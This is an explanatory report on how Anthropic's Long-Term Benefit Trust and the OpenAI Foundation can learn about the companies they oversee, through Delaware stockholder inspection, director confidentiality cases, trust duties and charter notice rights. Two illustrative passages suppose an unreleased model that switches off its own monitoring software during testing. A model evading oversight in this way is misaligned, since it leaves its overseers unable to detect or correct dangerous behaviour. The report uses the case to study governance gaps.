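# Information rights of trusts and foundations that oversee AI companies

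## The two bodies and the companies they oversee

Anthropic and OpenAI are for-profit developers of artificial intelligence (AI) that each answer in part to a separate body with a public mission. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a small group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), the nonprofit from which the company grew. Each body chooses directors of the company it oversees, and a committee of the Foundation can stop the release of an AI model.

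Powers like these matter only when the people who hold them know of a reason to use them. Trustees who could remove a director for ignoring a danger must first learn of the danger, and most of the information about an unreleased model is in test results, internal messages and employees' memories. This is why information rights are important. An information right is a legally enforceable claim to be told something, to attend something or to inspect something, and it is separate from any power to act on what one learns.

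Some terms of these rights appear in public filings or in agreements with state officials. Others are known only from the companies' own statements, and others are in private contracts. The agreement that governs Anthropic's Trust was not public in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous but careful post on the forum LessWrong.

### Three legal forms

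In an ordinary American corporation, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. The board of directors hires a chief executive to run the business. When Anthropic explained its own structure in 2023, it argued that this arrangement pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first, regardless of how the company's activities affect everyone else.

Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, offers a variant of the ordinary corporation called the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

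In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show what difference public benefit corporation (PBC) status can make. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, on Gadinis's account, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong man to own a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed other considerations. No one knows how far that freedom extends at a company worth a trillion dollars or more. The listed PBCs in the same story (Warby Parker, Lemonade, Veeva Systems) are all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

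The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests, but the public has no way to make them do so, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to fill this gap by giving a mission-bound body a say in who the directors are, though they chose very different bodies.

Anthropic chose a purpose trust. In a more familiar kind of trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, such as a family's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so somebody else needs legal standing to enforce it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lists the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The three lawyers designed the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their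 account is well informed but also partial. It is slightly odd that the listed enforcers of a trust with a duty to humanity are the company and its investors.

A nonprofit oversees and controls OpenAI. A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its board governs it for a charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can step in if the board strays from that purpose. A nonprofit may own all or part of a business, and it controls the business if it holds the stock that selects the directors.

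### Anthropic's Trust

The idea for the Trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large investment round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. In 2023 Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock. Only the Trust holds this stock, which gives it the power to elect and remove certain directors.

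The trust is designed to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the original five after a year-long search. The trustees have since elected their own successors, though Morley and colleagues note that they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. In 2026, Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. In October, Kahn (2026) reported the appointment of the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, one of the original five trustees, is joining its board.

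The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. Anthropic said it chose a gradual start because a young company works better with few people to consult, and because the delay left time to correct the experiment if it went wrong.

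Anthropic also said that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They were to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks. That seems a sensible use of part-time trustees, but staying out of daily business means they depend on others to tell them when a decision is no longer routine.

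In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston quotes the company as adding that Trust appointees now formed a majority. By October, however, on loops's count, the Trust had appointed only three of the six sitting directors. It had four of the board's seven seats, but only Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell filled them, and the fourth was vacant. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at that time, the chief executive could break a tie.

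The trustees' powers are also less permanent than a charter provision might suggest, because a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe and says that the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power, but its 2023 account gives no figures. The certificate of incorporation requires the Trust's own agreement to convert Class T stock into ordinary stock, and loops found no stockholder override in it. He infers that the override must be in the private trust agreement, which outsiders had not read.

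### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic filed its prospectus for an initial public offering on 26 October 2026. It priced its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

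There are five classes of common stock. Only one was for sale to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, noted. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out what each does:

- Class A is the ordinary stock that investors buy, with one vote per share.
- Class N has the same economic rights but, in general, no vote. Its holders are mainly strategic business partners.
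- Class T belongs to the Trust. It elects and removes the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board's authorized seats. It has no economic rights and no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, the Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director who is not a Class T director.
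- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders and votes only on certain limited matters.

Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express's reading of the amended prospectus. Public investors cannot outvote the founders on general matters, no matter how many shares they buy.

The Trust gets a majority of board seats, according to the prospectus cover, and The Tech Portal reports that it gets four of the seven. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives a more detailed breakdown, though it is an aggregator's rewrite of the Associated Press story and so a weaker source than the filing itself. It says that the Trust elects three directors outright, and the other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent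 of the board's nominating committee. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, likewise describes one of the Class T seats as "trickier" than the rest. The accounts are consistent if the seventh seat is a Class T seat with a condition attached, which is probably the right reading.

If so, the condition matters, because the Trust can be sure of only three of the seven directors. The founders' 50.1% vote decides another three. The director who could break a deadlock needs the approval of a committee that HeadTopics expects the founders to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on it, according to a Reuters report carried by the news site KSL. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic counts as one because of the Trust's power over the board, which is why a founder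 can sit on the committee that can reject the Trust's fourth director.

Readers of the filing differ on how much power the Trust has. According to thezvi, the founders will run the company indefinitely through their Class F share and can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, so the Trust will gain its full power only once enough founders have left. NDTV Profit emphasizes the Trust's influence over the board more, but notes that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The two views are compatible because the Trust acts on the company only through the directors it elects, and its hold on a majority of directors is firm only while the nominating committee agrees.

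### OpenAI after October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for research. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and in November 2023 the nonprofit's board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced a new structure. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity.

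OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26% when the deal closed, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to receive more stock if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable financial interest, because Class T stock carries no economic rights.

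The Foundation's 26% stake would not normally give it control of the PBC, but its Class N stock carries the power to appoint and remove directors. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but the two are unrelated.) According to OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every member of the PBC's board and can replace directors at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, notes that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but its right to remove them is not exclusive. A director might therefore be removed against the Foundation's wishes, although the Foundation would choose the successor.

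The attorneys general attached conditions in two documents, a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general (the California memorandum) and a Statement of No Objection from Delaware's (the Delaware statement). Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in them. The one it considers most important requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, when making decisions on safety and security. This is stricter than the ordinary PBC duty, under which directors balance the two.

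The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the PBC. It can require the company to halt the release of a model. Anthropic's Trust has no published power of this kind. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to stop the release, or replace those directors and hope that the new ones acted in time.

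The Foundation is much less separate from its company than the Trust is. At the restructuring it had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC. The California memorandum bars him from being a director of the PBC, and he attends its board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI committed to moving a second Foundation director into the same position within a year. It defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards "virtually identical" and said that, in the outlet's judgement, the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

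Seven of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they heard what that board heard. But they were also the people whose decisions the Foundation was supposed to check, and a fact that management keeps from the PBC's board is likely to stay hidden from most of the Foundation's board as well. Anthropic's trustees have the opposite difficulty. They are further from the company's decisions, so their information has to come from outside their own meetings.

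### Power, right, access and capacity

An overseer may or may not have each of four things that are easily confused. A power to decide is the legal ability to change what the company does, for example by replacing a director or halting a release. A right to information is the enforceable claim defined earlier. Access in practice is the information the overseer receives, whether or not anyone was obliged to provide it. Capacity to understand is the skill and time to interpret that information.

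Suppose engineers are testing a model three weeks before its launch. In a handful of runs, the model switches off the software that monitors it. The engineers write this up in an internal report.

An overseer might have the power to stop a model's launch but no right to information about the model. If no contract obliges the company to send the overseer a report on the model, and nobody volunteers one, the model may launch on schedule even though the overseer could have stopped it.

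An overseer might instead have only a right to information, such as a contract entitling it to any test report it requests. It does not know that this report exists, so it never asks. If it had asked, it might not have received an answer until after the launch, and it would have found the report hard to follow and had no power to stop anything.

A trustee can also get information without having a right to it or knowing how to interpret it. For example, a worried employee might forward the report to a trustee who cannot tell whether a handful of runs points to a faulty test or a dangerous model. Without a right to such reports, the trustee may not see the next one if no employee forwards it.

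Suppose an overseer has only capacity. Its members have spent years running such tests and could have understood the report in ten minutes, but they had no right to see it, no one showed it to them, and they had no power to delay the launch.

Having one of the four does not guarantee having the others. Lawyers can write a power or a right into a contract, and a court can enforce it. Access depends much more on habit and on the goodwill of the people who hold the information, and no contract can make a trustee understand a technical report. The table below covers only powers to decide.

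| Power | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose directors | Three of seven outright; a seventh director only with the nominating committee's consent | Every director of OpenAI Group PBC |
| Remove directors | The directors it elects; the seventh only with the same consent | Any director at any time, though its right to remove is not exclusive |
| Halt the release of a model | No direct power in published documents | Yes, through the SSC |

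## What owning shares entitles a trust or foundation to know

The Trust and the Foundation both own stock in Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives every stockholder some claim to information. Either company may have agreed to more by contract, but an overseer could still enforce these default rights if the contract turned out to be weak or absent. No court has applied this law to Anthropic's Trust or the OpenAI Foundation, so any account of how it would work for them is an inference from disputes among ordinary investors and, on one point, from English cases about family companies.

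### Demanding records under section 220

A stockholder's main default information right is to inspect the company's books and records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, lets any stockholder inspect and copy certain company records for a proper purpose. It sets no minimum holding and doesn't require that the stock pay dividends. The Trust should therefore qualify through its Class T stock, even though that stock has no economic rights, and the Foundation should qualify through its Class N stock. A single trustee probably could not make the demand alone, because the stock belongs to the Trust as a body.

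The stockholder must make the demand in writing and under oath, and send it to the company's registered office in Delaware or its principal place of business. A lawyer who makes the demand for a client must attach a power of attorney. A company can easily refuse a demand that omits these formalities. An opinion published by the Delaware Courts describes a case in which lawyers emailed FloSports a demand for an unnamed "group of investors". The company refused because the demand lacked an oath, a power of attorney and proof that the investors owned stock.

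The demand must also state a proper purpose, meaning one "reasonably related to a stockholder's interest as a stockholder". Investors usually want to value their shares or look into suspected wrongdoing. The Trust's interest is unusual because Class T stock does little except elect and remove certain directors, so its safest purpose is probably to decide whether a director it elected should stay. A general wish to know whether a model is safe may be harder to connect to the stock, although the Trust could argue that every stockholder in a PBC has an interest in the public benefit stated in the charter. The Foundation has an easier case because it also has a large economic stake.

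A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs some evidence of it. Before the 2025 amendments, courts had lowered the threshold to a "credible basis" for suspicion, according to Mondaq's *Dexit Strategy*. This standard requires far less than proof, but one anonymous rumour may not meet it.

Even a stockholder with a proper purpose must describe the records in its demand with reasonable particularity, and each record must relate specifically to that purpose. The company can black out unrelated passages and place reasonable restrictions on how the stockholder uses or distributes the records. Those restrictions might stop trustees from showing a technical document to an outside expert.

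If the company refuses the demand or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, which alone hears these disputes. The stockholder must then prove that it owns stock, that it made the demand in the right form and that its purpose is proper. If the stockholder wants only a list of stockholders, the company must instead prove that the purpose is improper. The court may decide the case summarily, without the full procedure of an ordinary lawsuit, but the statute sets no deadline for the decision.

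### What the 2025 amendments left open to inspection

Section 220 did not define "books and records" until 2025, and judges had come to read the phrase broadly. Inspection had once covered formal documents such as board minutes. By the early 2020s, courts were also granting access to emails and texts, some of them many years old, according to the law firm Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that some court-ordered inspections were close to the full exchange of evidence in a lawsuit.

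The Delaware legislature reversed much of this on 25 March 2025. The amended section covers every demand made after 17 February 2025, as Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) explains, so it would govern any new demand by the Trust or the Foundation. Besides the stock ledger and the list of stockholders, a stockholder can now normally inspect nine kinds of record:

- the certificate of incorporation, with any agreement it incorporates by reference;
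- the current bylaws, with any agreement they incorporate by reference;
- minutes of stockholder meetings, and written consents by stockholders, from the past three years;
- communications to stockholders generally from the past three years;
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of what the board or a committee did;
- materials given to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken";
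- annual financial statements for the past three years;
- certain agreements that give stockholders a say in how the company is governed;
- questionnaires in which directors and officers answer questions about their independence.

The words about incorporated agreements could allow any stockholder with a proper purpose to ask to read the private trust agreement, if Anthropic's certificate of incorporation incorporated it by reference. Merely mentioning the agreement in the certificate might not be enough.

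A trustee worried about a model would mainly want the board's minutes and the materials given to the board. The three-year limit applies to neither, but the materials are covered only if the board received them "in connection with actions taken". If managers show the board slides on safety tests and the board then votes to approve a release, a stockholder could ask for those slides. If the board only listens to the briefing, the company could argue that no action followed and that the slides are not covered. The minutes would still be open to inspection, but they may record only that the directors received an update on safety.

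The list does not include raw test results, engineers' messages or incident logs. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the amendments exclude communications by directors, officers and managers. A stockholder can therefore get a test report that somebody gave to the board for a decision, but normally not one that stayed with the engineers. Inspection shows an overseer roughly what the directors saw when they acted, but it is a poor way to find out about anything they were not shown.

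There are two exceptions. If a company lacks certain records, such as board minutes or financial statements, the court can order it to hand over their functional equivalent, which might include emails that record a decision. The court can also order the company to produce other specific records, but only if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary and essential to its purpose. That standard is much higher than "more likely than not", and it is especially hard to meet for a stockholder who has never seen the records.

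Later decisions have confirmed that section 220 is still a viable tool, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, though companies that document their boards' work thoroughly will benefit most from the new limits. Such a company can satisfy a demand with its minutes, and the stockholder will struggle to obtain other records. The amendments still allow a stockholder who is already suing the company to seek evidence like any other litigant, but that doesn't help an overseer that is trying to find out whether it has grounds to sue.

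### Subsidiaries and the benefit statement

Large companies often put research, data centers or foreign offices into subsidiaries. A stockholder in the parent can inspect a subsidiary's books and records if the parent already possesses and controls them. If the parent would first have to obtain them, the inspection must not breach an agreement with an outside party, and the subsidiary must not have a legal right to refuse the parent. A contract with a cloud provider or a government customer could therefore block some requests. The narrower definition of books and records seems to apply to subsidiaries too, so engineers' logs are no easier to get from a subsidiary than from the parent.

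Section 366 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires a PBC to give its stockholders, without their asking, a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board set, the standards it adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

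The Trust and the Foundation should both receive this statement as stockholders, but it is of limited help to an overseer. The board chooses the objectives and the standards, so a company could report truthfully on its charitable projects and published research but leave out a failed safety test that none of its standards measure. Section 366 also doesn't require the company to have an outsider check the statement. Statements can be two years apart, and several generations of models could be released and replaced in that time.

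Even if the statement gave the Trust cause for concern, the Trust might not be able to sue over it. Stockholders can enforce the directors' balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The Foundation's 26% is easily enough. Class T stock has no public market, so the Trust would probably struggle to show that its holding was worth $2 million. It might have to find other stockholders to join the suit.

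### What a director can see, and whom a director can tell

A sitting director has a far broader right than a stockholder. Under section 220, a director may examine the company's books and records "and other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and a company that objects must prove that the purpose is improper. A director is not limited to the nine categories and could ask for the raw test results. In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013), a judge of the Court of Chancery called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered in nature". The right extends to legal advice given to the board, and a company cannot inform some directors and not others. A director who cannot follow a technical record may bring in help to examine it.

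The Trust chooses several of Anthropic's directors, but those directors may not be free to tell the trustees what they learn. Directors owe their duties to the company and must normally keep its secrets. But investors who put a director on a board usually expect to hear what the board discusses, and Delaware courts have accepted such sharing in some circumstances.

Most of the cases are about attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets a client keep its lawyers' advice confidential. An investor sues the company, asks for legal advice the board received while the investor's director sat on it, and argues that the company could never have expected to keep that advice from the investor. The court then decides whether the investor was inside what judges call the "circle of confidentiality".

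Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest common stockholder, OTK. His fellow directors planned a major transaction without telling him, and shortly before they approved it, the company's lawyers assured him that nothing was under way. Laster ordered Morgans to give him most of the legal advice he had asked for. He wrote that a stockholder is "generally entitled to the same information as the director" if the director is its designee and everyone understands that he represents it. People often quote that sentence, but it made no difference to OTK, because Kalisman had promised not to share the privileged material. Cal Corporate Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) shows that a commentator thought the sentence inconsistent with a 1993 decision of the same court.

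Ten years later, in *Hyde Park v. FairXchange*, investors did get the documents. Two venture capital funds and the other holders of preferred stock had a contractual right to choose a director of FairXchange. They chose Ira Weiss, who also managed the two funds. Weiss disagreed with the other directors about an offer to buy the company, and the other preferred stockholders removed him. After the company was sold, the funds asked the court to set a fair price for their shares and sought legal advice that the board had received during Weiss's tenure. Laster held that they could have it because Weiss, as both a director and the funds' manager, "could not avoid sharing information" with them. The law firm Reed Smith's *Inside the Circle of Confidentiality* presents the decision as a restatement of longstanding precedent.

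The most useful case for the Trust is one that funds controlled by the financier Carl Icahn lost against the directors of Illumina, a genetics company. In 2023 the three funds owned about 1.4% of Illumina. They nominated Andrew Teno, an employee of another Icahn company, to the board, and Illumina's stockholders elected him. The funds had already demanded records under section 220, but they never replied when Illumina offered some on condition that they sign a confidentiality agreement. Teno passed confidential board material to Icahn, and the funds used it to write their lawsuit against the directors.

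The judge struck the material from the complaint. His opinion, *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (Fioravanti, 2024), drew from earlier cases two situations in which a director may share confidential information with a stockholder. In the first, the stockholder has a right to put the director on the board, by contract or through its voting power. In the second, the director controls the stockholder or owes it fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that a fund manager owes a fund. Neither situation applied to Teno, who had also agreed to a code of conduct that forbade him to give confidential information to others. The Delaware Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal in *Icahn Partners LP v. deSouza* (2024), so it has not ruled on whether the judge was right.

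### Applying the cases to the two bodies

Three of Anthropic's seven board seats fit the first situation well. The Trust fills them through the voting power of Class T stock, and no other stockholder can outvote it. If a court followed the *Icahn* opinion, those directors could probably tell the trustees what they learned on the board. Kalisman's case adds the condition that people understand the director to represent the stockholder. Anthropic could argue that a Class T director serves the whole company and does not represent the trustees, and the outcome might depend on how the private trust agreement describes the role.

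The seventh seat is more doubtful, because the Trust needs the nominating committee's consent to fill it. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) reads *Icahn* as requiring a stockholder to have the power to appoint a director or control the election before it comes inside the circle. Nominating a director or voting for one is not enough. The Trust controls who can be proposed for the seventh seat, but it shares control over who gets it. The funds in *Hyde Park* also had to share their power and still won, but Weiss managed those funds. A director who was not also a trustee would have no such tie to the Trust.

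A director may also be allowed to share information with the body that appointed them without being obliged to. In *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs Inc* (FindLaw), a court compelled disclosure to a German parent company that owned half of a joint venture and had put its own chief executive, Franz-Josef Kortüm, on the venture's board. The venture wanted him to inspect its records on condition that he kept them from the parent. The court refused to impose that condition because his duty to the parent would normally oblige him to report what he found. A Class T director who is not a trustee probably has no matching duty to the Trust. The trustees might therefore be able to receive information from such a director but not demand it, and their remaining leverage would be the power to replace a director who told them nothing.

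Anthropic could also limit in advance what directors can share with the Trust. Its directors may have signed a confidentiality policy like Illumina's, but it is unclear whether such a policy would bind a director whom the Trust is entitled to appoint. The judge in *Icahn* relied on Illumina's policy partly because Teno had no other permission to share information.

The company has three recognized ways to keep legal advice from a director, and so from the stockholder behind that director. It can agree on limits beforehand. The board can openly form a special committee without that director, and the committee can hire its own lawyers. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Court Rules Director and Funds He Represented Were Joint Clients* (2023) explains that the company can also withhold advice once it and the director are plainly in conflict, at which point the director can no longer expect to be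 treated as a client of the company's lawyers. Trustees would probably want information most when relations with management were already bad, which is also when the company would have the best case for withholding legal advice. However, these exceptions do not obviously cover a test report that no lawyer wrote.

The Foundation has a stronger case than the Trust because it fits both situations in *Icahn*. It appoints the PBC's whole board, and the seven people who sat on both boards at the restructuring owed duties to both organisations. The closest precedent is a 2018 case about the broadcaster CBS. Shari Redstone was a CBS director and the key decision-maker at its controlling stockholder, and the court thought it unrealistic to expect her to keep what she learned in one role out of her thinking in the other. The same must be true of the seven shared directors. It would also be hard for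 the PBC to use a special committee to exclude them, since they make up so much of its board.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), is only an observer on the PBC's board, so he does not have a director's right to inspect the company's records. He could probably hear what the seven directors who sit on both boards have learned, because they can share the company's confidential information with the Foundation. For anything they do not know, he depends on the separate terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general.

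These cases concerned legal advice in disputes over money, not safety. A judge might be more cautious if the information were the design of an unreleased model, or less cautious if the stockholder existed solely to guard against danger. Fioravanti notes that a director's freedom to share the company's secrets with a stockholder does not allow the stockholder to pass them on. Securities law adds further limits for a listed company such as Anthropic.

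### Whether an overseer has a duty to ask

English courts have held that trustees who control a company may have a duty to keep themselves informed about it. In *Re Lucking's Will Trusts* (1967), a trust held a majority of the shares in a family company. One of the trustees put a friend in charge of the business and did not properly check the large sums the friend was drawing from it. The judge held that trustee liable for failing to supervise the friend.

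In the better-known case, *Bartlett and Others v. Barclays Bank Trust Co. Ltd* (Chancery Division, 1980), a bank was trustee of almost all the shares in a family property company. The directors moved into speculative development and lost heavily on one project. The bank had not asked for any information beyond what it heard at annual meetings, and the court held it liable for the loss.

The resulting "Bartlett duty" applies to trustees whose shares give them control of a company or "a substantial measure of control", according to Walkers' *Anti-Bartlett provisions and the trustee's duty when selling trust-held real estate* (2026). These trustees must keep themselves informed about the company's affairs and the directors' plans, and be willing to act on what they learn. They could stay informed through regular board reports or by appointing a representative to the board.

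If Delaware law imposed this duty, it would fit the Trust fairly well, because the Trust has at least a substantial measure of control over Anthropic's board and already appoints directors. But the English judges were protecting the value of shares that belonged to a family. Class T stock has no such value, so a court would have to extend the duty from looking after property to serving a purpose. The parties listed as able to enforce the Trust, which are the company and groups of its investors, may also not be eager to sue the trustees for asking too few questions.

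Professional trustees disliked the Bartlett duty, so their lawyers began adding a clause to trust deeds that excuses trustees from supervising the companies they own. Such clauses are now common, according to HSF Kramer's *Hong Kong court tackles Beddoe applications and Bartlett clauses* (2014). A typical one says that the trustees need not look into a company's business unless they already know of dishonesty, which gives them some reason to avoid finding out. Lawyers have since argued about how far such clauses can go, and according to Wilberforce Chambers' *Disputes trusts hold corporate structures*, recent litigation has dealt with both this question and trustees' ability to get information from companies they own.

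English decisions do not bind Delaware courts, and Delaware trust law leaves much more to the people who write the trust. Section 3303 of title 12 of the Delaware Code lets a trust agreement restrict or eliminate most of a trustee's duties, though it cannot excuse willful misconduct. Anthropic's trust agreement could therefore impose a strict duty to stay informed or contain the equivalent of an anti-Bartlett clause, and one would have to read it to know which.

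The nearest Delaware rule for the Foundation is the corporate-law duty of directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of an ice-cream maker to go ahead after contaminated ice cream killed three people, because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. By analogy, the PBC's directors need a way to hear about dangerous models. It is less clear that the Foundation's board has a separate duty to monitor a company it controls, though its charitable purpose and its power to halt releases both suggest that it does. The attorneys general would be the natural ones to make that argument.

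### A rumour three weeks before a launch

Suppose a trust like Anthropic's oversees a listed AI company that plans to release a model on Monday 22 March 2027. The trustees have no contractual right to information. On Monday 1 March, a trustee hears from a former employee that the model switched off the software monitoring it in a few test runs.

The trustees meet on Wednesday and agree to use section 220. Their lawyer drafts a demand under oath and attaches a power of attorney. The stated purpose is to decide whether to remove any of the directors the trustees elected. The trustees ask for board minutes and papers about the model, and for the engineers' report on the test. The company receives the demand on Friday 5 March and has until Friday 12 March to reply.

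On the 12th the company offers redacted minutes, subject to a confidentiality agreement, but refuses to provide the report because the board never received it. The minutes show that the board discussed "release readiness" in February but do not mention monitoring software. The trustees sue on Monday 15 March, a week before the launch.

To get the report, the trustees must persuade the court that they have a compelling need for it and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is necessary and essential to their purpose. Their only evidence is one person's account of the report, which they have not read. Even if the judge moves quickly, the company can ask for time to respond, and the case will very probably be unresolved on 22 March. If the trustees win in the summer, they will learn what was wrong with the model only after people have been using it for months.

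The trustee could instead have called one of the Trust's directors on 1 March. That director, if willing, could ask for the engineers' report the same afternoon, without an oath or a five-day wait, and have an expert help read it. If the company refused, it would have to convince a court that the director had an improper reason for asking about a safety test. If it complied, the director could raise the matter with the board before the launch and, if the Delaware cases apply as they seem to, tell the trustees what the report said.

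## What Anthropic's trust is told and consulted about

Anthropic's trustees have a contract with the company, unlike the trustees in the launch example, who had to rely on section 220 because they had no such contract. Anthropic's charter also entitles its trustees to advance notice of some decisions, and the company has promised in its safety policy to send them reports and ask for their views.

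Together these documents give the Trust three kinds of rights. A right to notice of an event means the company must tell the trustees about it whether or not they ask. A right to consultation means the company must hear the trustees' views before making a decision, but can then ignore them. A right to request information lets the trustees get information the company hasn't volunteered, but they have to know enough to ask for it.

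| What the Trust can expect | Kind of claim | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning before a sale or transfer of stock with half or more of the votes | Notice | Charter |
| Warning before the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model | Notice | Charter |
| Safety test results, and reports before a model's release | Notice | Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy |
| A hearing before the safety policy changes | Consultation | Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy |
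| Information and resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose | Request | Private agreement with the company |

The trustees could probably go to court over the charter or the private agreement, but probably not over the safety policy, which is a set of rules Anthropic wrote for itself. The policy's promises are therefore not information rights in the strict sense.

### Advance notice under the charter

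The Trust has the notice rights as the holder of Class T stock. In 2023 Anthropic called them "protective provisions", a term venture capital investors use for clauses that stop a company from taking certain steps without their consent. The Trust's version is weaker, because Anthropic only has to notify the trustees before it acts.

Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the Trust, describe the triggers in general terms, as key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization. People who have read versions of the charter have identified two of these actions.

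An early version of Anthropic's charter required the company to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock with 50% or more of the votes. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments on the blog AI Lab Watch, described this requirement in his post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

Five days gives the trustees little time, since they have other jobs. If the notice arrived on a Friday, they would have until Wednesday to understand the deal, talk to the directors they elected and decide whether to replace any of them. A demand for records under Section 220 would not help them find out more in time, because a company has five business days to answer. Those always include a weekend, so the notice period would end before the answer was due.

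The Trust also has no known veto over such a sale. loops presumes that the notice is meant to let the Trust act through its directors. The trustees would at least not need other stockholders' support to remove a director, since nobody else holds Class T stock.

The other known trigger, which loops found in the charter as amended in September 2026, is the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model. Of the known notice provisions, this one is the most closely related to model safety. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Handing them to another company or a government would be very hard to undo, so it makes sense for the Trust to hear about it beforehand. loops does not give the length of the notice period or explain how capable a model has to be. If the definition relies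 on Anthropic's own tests, then whether the trustees are notified depends on the company's assessment of its own model.

The trustees would not learn from either trigger that a model had failed a safety test. Customers normally use Anthropic's models over the internet and never receive the weights, so an ordinary release is probably not a transfer. Training a dangerous model or using one inside the company is not a transfer either. If the launch example had happened at Anthropic, neither trigger would have produced a warning, because the company was only planning to offer the model to customers.

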